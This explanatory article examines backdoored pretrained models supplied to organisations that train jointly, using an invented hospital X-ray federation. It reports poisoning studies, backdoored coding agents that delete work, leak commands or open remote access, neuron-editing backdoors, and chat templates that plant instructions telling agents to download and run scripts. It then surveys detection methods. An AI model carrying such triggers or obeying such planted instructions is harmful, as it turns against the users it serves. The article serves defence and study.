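# Hidden triggers in pretrained models from outside organisations used in joint training

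## What a backdoored model is and how organisations train models together

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour hidden in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that appears only when an input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a pattern in an image or some other condition. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Some researchers call this a trojan. Organisations that train a model together often start from a model that somebody else built, so any backdoor in that model reaches all of them at once.

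Suppose ten hospitals want a model that sorts chest X-rays into "urgent" and "routine". No hospital has enough images, and privacy rules stop them from pooling what they have. An outside laboratory offers an image model that it has already trained for this job on a large archive of its own. Each hospital trains the model further on its own X-rays, and a coordinating server merges the results into one shared model. The hospitals do not know that the laboratory's model has a backdoor, which makes it classify any X-ray with a certain small mark as "routine", whatever the patient's condition.

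The laboratory is the supplier and the hospitals are a consortium. The laboratory delivers a pretrained model, which has already been through a long and costly round of training. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on new data, and it can change all of the weights or only some. A variant that needs less computation leaves the supplied weights as they are and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a widely used kind of adapter. Starting from an existing model saves time and money. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) pointed out that training an image network from scratch often took weeks on many processors, while adapting an existing one could take a few hours on a single processor.

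### The backdoor as a conditional rule

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the backdoor as a rule with two branches:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* a possible output, *θ* the model's weights and *T* the trigger. *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to *y* given *x*. The superscript *b* marks the baseline behaviour, and *t* marks the target behaviour, which the attacker wants. For an X-ray of a collapsed lung, the baseline branch might give 97% to "urgent" and 3% to "routine". For the same X-ray with the mark added, the target branch might give 2% to "urgent" and 98% to "routine".

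The backdoor is stored in the model's weights, not in its code. An attacker could in principle add a second network to detect the trigger, but in the setting that Gu and colleagues studied, the user specifies the architecture and would notice the addition. The attacker therefore has to find weights that make the specified architecture both perform its normal task and detect the trigger. Someone who opened the model file would still see a network of the expected shape. In their traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

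Real backdoors don't always fit the formula. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave language models fragments of their triggers and found that a fragment was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token (a word or piece of a word) worked roughly half the time. A trigger can also be a feature that already occurs in the input, rather than something an attacker adds. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) describe image models that misclassify every car with a racing stripe, so an unaltered photograph can activate the backdoor.

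A model can also have something like a hidden trigger that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, describes "natural trojans" as shortcuts that a model picks up from its training data, such as an association between cows and grassy backgrounds. Someone who discovers such a shortcut may be able to exploit it much like a planted trigger.

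### Why a test on clean data misses it

Researchers usually describe a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, which for a classifier usually means placing them in the attacker's chosen class. Suppose the hospitals could compare the laboratory's model with an honestly trained twin:

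| Invented figures | 1,000 X-rays without the mark | 200 urgent X-rays with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 950 correct (clean accuracy 95%) | 6 called "routine" (attack success rate 3%) |
| Backdoored model | 950 correct (clean accuracy 95%) | 190 called "routine" (attack success rate 95%) |

The hospitals can fill in only the middle column, because the right-hand one requires knowing what the mark looks like, and only the attacker knows that. The images in an ordinary test set don't carry the mark, so they all fall under the baseline branch of the rule, where the two models are equally good.

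An accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor through X-rays that carry the mark by chance. If the mark occurs naturally in one X-ray in 100,000, a test on 1,000 images has about a 1% chance of including one. That image would lower the measured accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while the sampling error on a test of this size is about 0.7 points. A larger test does not help much, because a million images would include only about ten with the mark, and ten extra errors in a million would not noticeably change the measured accuracy.

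Attack success rates need a baseline too, because even a model without a backdoor misclassifies some inputs as the attacker's chosen class. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, measured rates from 0.3% to 11% in unattacked image classifiers, depending on the dataset and how they divided it among the participants. A rate of 10% can therefore occur with a weak backdoor or without one.

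*BadNets* shows the same pattern in experiments with real models. On clean images of handwritten digits, the error rate was 0.50% for the network without a backdoor and 0.48% for the backdoored one, but the backdoored network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of images with the trigger. *BadNets* also tests three backdoored traffic-sign detectors, each with a different sticker as its trigger. Their average accuracies on clean images were 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. All three classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger sticker as speed-limit signs.

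In one of the three detectors, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which the averages did not show. A class-by-class comparison with a detector without the backdoor would have exposed the drop, but someone who downloads a model has no such detector to compare it with. Gu and colleagues assume that the user accepts a model if its accuracy on held-out data reaches some target, and that the attacker knows about this test and trains the model to pass it.

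*BadNets* was also an early statement of the supply-chain problem. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) credit it as the first backdoor poisoning attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Besides users who pay someone else to train a model, Gu and colleagues considered users who download one from a public repository and adapt it. They took a backdoored detector of American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The new model's accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a model without the backdoor, put through the same steps, lost only 2.5 points. The backdoor's effect had partly survived the retraining, since the trigger lowered the model's accuracy but no longer produced one chosen answer nine times in ten.

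### One round of federated averaging

The hospitals cannot pool their X-rays, so they use federated learning, in which each party trains on its own data and shares model updates instead of data. An update is the change in weights that one party computes in one round. Researchers at Google introduced both the name and the standard method, federated averaging: McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had mobile phones in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for hospitals. A round has five steps, which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, set out as a general template:

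1. The server chooses which parties take part.
2. It sends them the current global model, the shared model that everybody is improving.
3. Each party trains that model for a while on its own data.
4. The server collects the resulting updates and combines them.
5. It applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round begins.

With federated averaging, steps 4 and 5 come down to one line:

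$$
w_{r+1} = w_r + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl(w^{k}_{r+1} - w_r\bigr)
$$

The global weights at the start of round *r* are *w*<sub>r</sub>, which party *k* has turned into its own version, *w*<sup>k</sup><sub>r+1</sub>. The difference in brackets is that party's update. Party *k* holds *n*<sub>k</sub> of the *n* training examples held by all the parties taking part, so a hospital with more X-rays has more influence.

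Suppose one weight in the shared model is 0.50, and three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images train it to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.90. Their updates are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.40. Weighted by each hospital's share of the images (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), the updates add up to +0.07, so the new global value is 0.57. The smallest hospital's update was by far the largest, but weighting reduced its contribution to +0.04.

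After *R* rounds, the global model's weights equal *w*<sub>0</sub>, the weights the laboratory delivered, plus the sum of *R* averaged updates. The updates may happen to cancel whatever part of *w*<sub>0</sub> carries the backdoor, but the procedure is not designed to do this, since each hospital trains only to improve performance on its own unmarked X-rays. If the hospitals train adapters instead, they average only the adapter weights, and *w*<sub>0</sub> remains unchanged in the final system.

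The hospitals also cannot easily avoid starting from the same model, because averaging their models depends on it. In this consortium, the shared starting point is the supplier's model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images, and averaged the weights of each pair. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it fitted the full training set considerably better than either network alone.

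### A few institutions or many devices

Ten hospitals form a small federation, a setting Avent and colleagues call cross-silo. It typically involves 2 to 100 organisations that are nearly always available and can join every round, and the server can identify each one by name. The other common setting, cross-device, involves as many as ten billion phones or sensors. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices for each round. At least 5% of those are expected to drop out, and most will probably never take part again.

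The distinction between cross-silo and cross-device training affects how well an experiment's results apply to a consortium. Li and colleagues, for instance, usually simulated the cross-silo setting with 10 participants who all joined every round, which is close to the hospitals' situation. For the cross-device setting, they usually had 100 participants and sampled a tenth of them each round. This reproduces the sampling in a real network of phones, but with far fewer participants.

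Federations also differ in how similar the parties' data are. If someone shuffled all the X-rays and divided them among the hospitals at random, each hospital's collection would be roughly representative of the whole. Such data are called IID, for "independent and identically distributed". Real hospitals have non-IID data because, for example, one treats children, another has older scanners, and a third receives mostly emergency cases. These differences make the hospitals' updates point in different directions even when every hospital is honest, so an unusual update may be a sign of either tampering or unusual data.

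### Three threats with overlapping names

People who warn about "backdoored" or "poisoned" models can mean quite different things, and the technical literature does not use the two terms consistently. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" both when a participant sends malicious updates and when a supplier ships a malicious model. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) call a model file "backdoored" when it contains hidden program code.

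Hidden code is an ordinary software attack. Many models are shared in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when loaded, so opening the file is enough to run an attacker's commands. Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, that steal passwords or open a remote connection to the victim's machine. According to Kellas and colleagues, 44.9% of the repositories there with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files in March 2025. A newer format, SafeTensors, stores only weight values, so it cannot carry code. It does not protect against a backdoor like the one in the hospitals' model, which consists entirely of weight values and is therefore stored intact.

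A dishonest participant can attack the federation from inside, because it controls its own data and training and can send the server an update designed to plant a backdoor in the global model. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a single attacker chosen for a single round brought the joint model to 100% accuracy on the attacker's hidden task. In their word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker needed only 8 compromised participants to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 400 for an attacker who could only tamper with training data. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of the updates but no individual update, makes a dishonest participant harder to catch.

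In the invented case, the hospitals' file contains no malicious code and all ten hospitals are honest, but the backdoor was already in the starting weights when the model arrived. The laboratory may not have put it there deliberately. Bullwinkel and colleagues list three ways a backdoor can get in: an attacker trains a backdoored model and uploads it, an attacker plants documents on the web that someone else later uses to train a model, or a well-meaning developer includes poisoned data by mistake. In the second and third cases, the supplier may know no more about the trigger than its customers do.

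Defences built against dishonest participants check the updates that the hospitals make to *w*<sub>0</sub>, but not *w*<sub>0</sub> itself. Many use robust aggregation, which combines updates in ways that discard or limit unusual ones. Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested several such defences against a similar attack, in which poisoned data from an outside model shaped every participant's starting weights. The participants then trained on clean local data, so their updates showed little that was abnormal, and none of the defences stopped the attack. That attack did have an advantage over a one-off delivery of a backdoored model, because the server kept using the poisoned data throughout training.

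## Recording where the model came from and how it enters the project

Before training begins, the hospitals have to examine the laboratory's model. They can start without running it, by recording which files come from outside, who made them, what they were based on, and who has been able to change them since. The record is also useful later, because some tests for tampering need an untouched copy of the original for comparison.

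### Five routes into the shared model

The hospitals start with weights from an outside model, which every hospital then changes through training. An outside model can also serve as a frozen feature extractor, which turns each X-ray into a list of numbers and stays fixed while the hospitals train a small classifier on those numbers. The hospitals might download a finished adapter instead of training one. In distillation, an outside model can be the teacher, whose outputs a new model (the student) learns to imitate. An outside generator can produce synthetic training examples where real ones are scarce or private.

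| What comes from outside | Who could have altered it | Who can still examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The supplier, the authors of its training data, and anyone able to write to the stored file | Every party that receives the file, but after the first round only if somebody kept a copy |
| Frozen feature extractor | The same people | Every party that holds the file, at any time; only the supplier, if the parties send it images and get numbers back |
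| Adapter | Its author, and everyone who could have altered the base model | Every party that holds both the adapter and its base model |
| Teacher for distillation | Its supplier, and whoever controls the inputs or software with which it works | The party that holds the teacher's weights; the others see at most its outputs |
| Generator of synthetic data | Its supplier, and whoever writes its prompts or stores its output | The party that holds the generator's weights; the others can examine the examples, if they receive them |

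One delivered file can be the product of several of these routes that are not visible in the file itself. The laboratory may have started from a public image network, fine-tuned it on its own archive, and used another company's model to label images that no radiologist had time for. In that case, at least three organisations have shaped the model. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all such outside material fully. Ten hospitals can at least divide the work, with one tracing the public network and another tracing the labels.

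A teacher or generator is easy to leave out of the record because none of its weights end up in the shared model, but it can still influence that model through data in ways that are hard to see. Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic prompted a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, it came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. This worked only when teacher and student had the same base model, so the record should name the base model of every teacher and generator. The experiment shows that the hospitals could read every synthetic example and still miss an unwanted influence, though it does not show that a backdoor trigger would pass from model to model in the same way.

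### How an honest supplier can pass on a backdoor

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web. Anyone can publish there, and nobody reads all of the text. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, which suggested that large models were fairly safe.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share of poisoned training data matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned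 documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times. The backdoor was a simple one that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured its success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and with 250 or more documents the rise was above 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

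Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama, Meta's open language model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. A supplier's assurance that 99.9% of its data comes from trusted sources is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in language models and can't be assumed to hold for X-ray classifiers.

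In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. Souly and colleagues did not test this. Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then trained each model, using only clean data, to work as an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

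The backdoor survived in the 4-billion-parameter model, though how well depended on the trigger. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. When it was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert into text the agent reads, the figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs. After pretraining, the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%, so the supplier would have had no reason to suspect anything.

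Counting the best of 32 attempts makes an attack look stronger than a single-attempt rate would. An agent that produced the command in 8% of attempts on every prompt would score about 93%. The measure makes sense for an agent that meets the same trigger repeatedly, but it is not comparable with the attack success rates of image classifiers.

Hu and colleagues also used far more poison than was used in the gibberish experiment. Their 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500, the model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single run with the rare string. An attacker who wants a harmful action that lasts through later training may therefore need many more than 250 documents. The two results are compatible, because Hu and colleagues varied the poison in a dataset of fixed size and so could not separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their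 share.

Something similar has happened by accident in a commercial model. According to Banerjee, the training data for xAI's Grok 4 included many X posts by a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who publishes prompts that get around models' safety rules. Typing an exclamation mark and the name "Pliny" was then enough to switch off Grok 4's safety rules. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this.

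### Backdoors added after pretraining

An attacker who comes in later does not need a developer to collect the right web pages. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both let an attacker run code on the machine of someone who uses a coding agent. A coding agent is a language model that reads a programmer's files and runs commands.

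Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built such checkpoints in *Kerkoporta*. Their attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it with an innocent description, and has no control over it afterwards. They used two models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, and three harmful actions: deleting the user's work, leaking the user's commands, and opening the machine to remote control. In their most successful configuration, the agent carried out the harmful action in 96.2% of the trials in which it met the trigger during an ordinary task. Without the trigger, it rarely did so.

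A buyer comparing benchmark scores would have seen mixed results. The smaller backdoored model ended up ahead of the original on a set of terminal tasks (35.6% against 31.0%) and slightly behind on a set of real software bugs (40.9% against 42.9%). The larger one stayed behind on both, by about four and seven points. That might make a careful buyer suspicious, but Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on clean data lowered small coding models' scores by about five points.

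Syros and colleagues also tied a backdoor to one particular coding program. It succeeded in that program in 62.8% of trials with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger, but never in a different program. Anyone who tests a supplied agent in one environment and deploys it in another may therefore miss the behaviour during testing, even if they happen to use the right trigger.

Anyone who can write to the stored model file may be able to add a backdoor without training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons can give an agent a backdoor. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that this technique, called Lazarus, repurposes rarely active neurons and that the agent still behaves normally in standard safety evaluations. An intruder could get write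 access through a compromised account, a development pipeline or a storage system, so models from inside the project are also at risk. In the hospitals' federation, the obvious target would be the coordinating server, which stores the global model between rounds.

Banerjee worries less about direct changes to weights, because developers save snapshots during training along with each snapshot's error on held-out data, and sudden damage would stand out. That is convincing for the crude changes Banerjee discusses, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise, but an edit that leaves normal behaviour alone would probably not show up in the error. The snapshots would still be useful for comparing the weights themselves. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's threat analysts recommend comparing every checkpoint with the base model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update.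 This can help reveal a Lazarus edit, which makes large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly.

### What a hash or a signature proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. The laboratory can compute the hash of its model on the day it finishes training, and each hospital can compute the hash of the file it downloads. If the two match, the files are identical and nobody has edited the weights on the way. This check cannot detect anything that happened before the laboratory computed its hash. The hospitals should get the laboratory's hash through a separate channel, such as a phone call or a contract, because an intruder who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the hash next to it.

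Comparing hashes also shows whether everyone is using the same version. The owner of a repository can change a model without changing its name, so ten hospitals that each download "the latest version" during the same week might start from different weights. This would complicate any investigation and could spoil the averaging. A frozen feature extractor is even easier to check because its hash should stay the same in every round.

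A digital signature connects a file to a publisher. The laboratory signs the file's hash with a private key that only it should hold, and the hospitals verify the signature with the matching public key. If the signature is valid, somebody with access to the laboratory's private key signed exactly this file. The weights may still contain a backdoor, because the laboratory could have trained on poisoned data without knowing it and then signed the result.

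The person using the key may not be its owner either. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that in June 2026, attackers spreading malware called Miasma hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages. The packages carried signatures under SLSA, a scheme for documenting how software was built, so anyone who checked only for a signature would have let them through. These were ordinary software packages, but an attacker with a stolen credential could release a signed malicious model in the same way.

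Hashes and signatures therefore give the hospitals good protection against tampering after delivery and help them trace the source if something goes wrong. They cannot show that the model is clean. Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure exists for certifying a downloaded checkpoint as free of backdoors.

### Records of data and earlier training

To learn what happened before signing, the hospitals need the model's history. Banerjee proposes signed records of how a developer trained a model and on what data, with checksums (hashes used to detect changes) at every stage, and regular checks of the deployed weights against a reference hash. For the laboratory's X-ray model, a useful record might contain:

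- the hash of every delivered file, and how the hospitals obtained the laboratory's public key;
- the public network the laboratory started from, with its hash and download date;
- every later round of fine-tuning, with the organisation that did it and the data it used;
- any teacher or generator that supplied labels or images, and its base model;
- the people and systems able to write to the stored weights, including those on the hospitals' side.

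The hospitals can verify some of these entries themselves. If the starting network is still public, they can download it and compare its hash and weights with those the laboratory declared. They have to trust the laboratory for most of the rest, especially the training data, because privacy rules probably prevent it from sharing its archive, just as they prevent the hospitals from sharing theirs. A signature on the record is useful in a dispute because it shows who made these statements and that nobody has changed them since, but it does not show that they are true.

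A protected copy of the training data would allow a stronger test. Banerjee suggests running the whole dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, because poisoned examples contain the trigger and should activate the backdoor. This requires access to both the data and the model, so here the laboratory would have to run the test. It would take a lot of computation, and the laboratory would need some idea of what misbehaviour to look for.

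The test would also miss a trigger that never appears in the data. Banerjee cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples that fitted the good Terminator of the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's evil Terminator. Each training example was harmless, and the model arrived at both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising.

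In their report for the US government, Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on a model's provenance with careful data sourcing, filtering at run time, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They also want organisations to have a dedicated team or a certification body that tests models by attacking them before they are deployed in critical systems. However, Banerjee finds no framework for keeping weights unaltered that is comparable to the one RAND, a US research institute, has published on keeping them secret.

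### Malicious models found in public repositories

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a security researcher's scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two sources, downloaded 2,428 times in total. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so there may have been fewer victims than the title says. All five were language models in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers.

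One source, which Düzgün calls Mir2k, had hidden a Windows remote-control program at the end of two model files. Software that loads a GGUF file reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so the extra bytes did not affect the model and produced no warning. In one file, the program was compressed, and Düzgün warns that antivirus software does not recognise it in that form. A clean malware scan therefore means only that the scanner recognised nothing malicious in the places it checked.

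The hidden program could not start by itself. Mir2k later rewrote the models' chat templates, the small programs that assemble a conversation into the text a model reads. The new templates included an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it. A consortium that had recorded the hashes of its first download would have noticed that a later download was different, but the hashes would not have shown that the first one already contained the program.

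The other source used a template that checked the user's message for a trigger phrase and, when it found one, inserted a false instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. To a user, this looks just like a backdoored model, but the weights can be clean. Anyone who opens the template can read the rule, so the defender has a much easier problem than with a rule spread over millions of weights.

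SafeTensors would have stopped only part of this. Its loader rejects a file with extra bytes after the weights, so an attacker cannot append a program. But models in that format still come with chat templates, usually in a separate file, which can carry the same false instructions. The hospitals' image classifier has no chat template, but if they also adopted a language model to draft reports, someone would have to read or replace its template. Düzgün also offers a tool that rebuilds a clean GGUF file around the original weights, but any backdoor in those weights would remain.

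Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this counts only malicious files and templates, and the scan was not designed to find backdoors in weights. None of the incidents described here involved a trigger that someone had deliberately put into released weights. The Hugging Face attackers used files and templates, Grok 4's trigger was apparently an accident, and Miasma spread through software packages. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus either. This lack of cases is only weak evidence that such models are rare, because a victim who tested one in the usual way would have found nothing to report.

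## Scanning the model before training starts

Once the records are complete, the hospitals know where the laboratory's file came from, but not whether its weights contain a backdoor. They have the weights, can run the model on any input, and can read the numbers it computes along the way. They should scan the model before the first round of joint training, which will change the weights the laboratory delivered.

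### Searching for the trigger in an image classifier

Trigger inversion means searching for an input pattern that makes a suspect model misbehave. The standard example is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. To make an honest digit classifier read every picture as a 7, somebody would have to paint over much of each picture. If the classifier has a backdoor that leads to 7, changing a few pixels is enough. The defender therefore works out, for each class in turn, the smallest change that pushes pictures of every kind into that class:

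$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\bigl(t,\, f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1
$$

Here *f* is the suspect model, *X* a set of clean images and *t* the class being tested. The pattern Δ is an image the same size as the input. The mask *m* gives each pixel a value from 0, which keeps the original pixel, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern. The loss ℓ is small when the model outputs *t*. The last term sums the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets how much weight a small mask gets relative to making the model output *t*.

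The search adjusts the mask and pattern in small steps, using the gradient to find the direction that lowers the total fastest. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. The defender also needs some clean images and has to repeat the search for every class.

The result is a list of mask sizes, and one that is much smaller than the others is suspicious. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives sizes of 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105 and 20. The median is 99.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives about 3.7. The last class is 79.5 below the median, so its anomaly score is 79.5 / 3.7, or about 21, which is above the threshold of 2. No other class scores above 1.5.

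Medians matter here because the outlier would distort an ordinary average. The ten sizes have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of about 24, which is mostly due to the 20. The suspicious class would therefore be only three standard deviations from the mean.

The test does not work on the hospitals' model because the model has only two classes, "urgent" and "routine". The median of two mask sizes is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and both score 0.67, however different they are. The hospitals would need another basis for comparison, such as the mask sizes that the same search gives for X-ray classifiers they trust.

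The search returns a pattern as well as a size, and the hospitals can add that pattern to new X-rays to check whether the model then classifies urgent cases as routine. The pattern may not look like the laboratory's mark, because the search can return any pattern that produces the same answer. In a 2024 competition described by Reese and colleagues, 100 people looked at patterns that the teams had recovered from an image model and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. With one team's method, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 17% recognised a strawberry patch. For triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as a wood-grain texture, the figure was 5% to 27%.

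Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is small and works on every kind of input. A backdoor that responds only to cars with a racing stripe, or to a change of style across the whole image, may not produce an unusually small mask. The search can also find a "natural trojan", a trigger that nobody planted but that the hospitals would still want to know about.

### Why the search is hard in a language model

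A pixel can become slightly brighter, so a search can improve an image pattern gradually. Text has no such intermediate steps, because each token is a separate vocabulary entry. A defender can instead search over lists of numbers like those the model uses to represent tokens, but the best list may not correspond to any token.

Trying every combination of tokens is not realistic either. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. A computer testing a million per second would need about a billion years to test them all.

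With a language model, the defender also has no short list of possible targets to check. A digit classifier has ten classes, but a language model can produce any text, and a backdoor may change the kind of answer without fixing its words. For example, a backdoor may make an agent delete files or a model write insecure code, and neither behaviour has a single output that the search could look for.

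In their report on the US programme TrojAI, Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. But they consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

### Signs of tampering in the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of tampering without running the model on any input. The defender summarises each layer in a few numbers and passes them to a much smaller model, the detector, which returns a score. The detector has been trained on a collection of clean and backdoored models to recognise suspicious values.

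The simplest summaries of a layer are the minimum, maximum, average and spread of its weights. Others are the singular values of its weight matrix, which show how strongly the layer acts in each of several independent directions. A layer with singular values 10, 1 and 1 acts mainly in one direction, while a layer with 4, 4 and 4 acts equally in three. Training a model to respond to a trigger may add or strengthen a direction, which would change the singular values.

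Reese and colleagues report detectors' results as ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. One team's method, based on weight statistics, scored 0.95 to 0.99 in five TrojAI rounds covering reinforcement learning, language processing and malware detection. It scored 0.75 on object-detection models and 0.72 in another malware round. Analysing all the models took 9 to 50 minutes in six of the seven rounds. The object-detection round took 34 hours because the team extracted many more features from those models.

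The method takes more work than these times include, because it needs reference models. Several TrojAI datasets contained between 120 and 288 models. To build a similar collection, the hospitals would have to train many X-ray classifiers, plant backdoors in about half of them, and guess what kind of trigger an attacker might use. In one experiment with small networks that classify pictures of clothing, 20 models were enough for a ROC-AUC above 0.95. Detection stayed good when the test models had a different trigger from the training models. Those networks had only three or five layers, so a large X-ray model may need a bigger collection.

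If the suspect model started from a public network, the defender can use that network as a reference, subtracting its weights and analysing only the changes. Reese and colleagues report that subtraction raised a simple linear detector's ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 for one set of object-detection models. On another set of object-detection models, the linear detector was close to guessing with or without subtraction, although a different detector reached 0.93.

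The model's history also affects how a defender should compare its weights with those of other models. Neurons within a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from different random weights may therefore contain similar neurons in a different order, so comparing them weight by weight is of little use. Sorting the weights by size first raised the linear detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit networks. When all the models came from the same kind of pretrained network, their neurons were already aligned, and sorting removed useful information, lowering the score from 1.00 to 0.80 on one such set.

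Weight analysis works less well on large models. A backdoor in a small network requires large changes to individual weights, which stand out, but in a large network many small changes can produce the same effect, and each looks like ordinary variation. Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as model size increased, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They add that size was not the only difference, because larger models also produce more features, so a detector needs more examples to learn from.

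Their reasoning implies that spare capacity matters as well as size. A large network with an easy task has much more room for a hidden rule than one that needs most of its weights for a difficult task. A hidden rule would probably be hard to find in an image network with hundreds of millions of weights that only has to separate urgent from routine X-rays.

A high score is also hard to act on because it does not identify a trigger. The hospitals could tell the laboratory that its weights look unusual, but they could not demonstrate any misbehaviour. One of the TrojAI teams suggests using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious ones.

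### Scanning an adapter

If the hospitals download a finished adapter, they should scan it before merging it with the base model. An adapter contains only changes to that model, so there are far fewer weights to search and no original weights to hide the signal. Sun, Cong and colleagues introduced a detector for this purpose, PEFTGuard, in 2024. It is a neural network trained on clean and backdoored adapters to classify others directly from their weights.

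Simple statistics can also work. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a method that uses the concentration, entropy and distribution of an adapter's singular values. Its test set had 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for a language model with 3 billion weights. Accuracy was 97%, compared with 80% for calling every adapter clean, and fewer than 2% of clean adapters were false alarms. If the accuracy and false alarm rate were both measured on the full test set, the method made about 15 errors, of which at most 7 were false alarms, so it missed roughly 8 or more of the 100 poisoned adapters.

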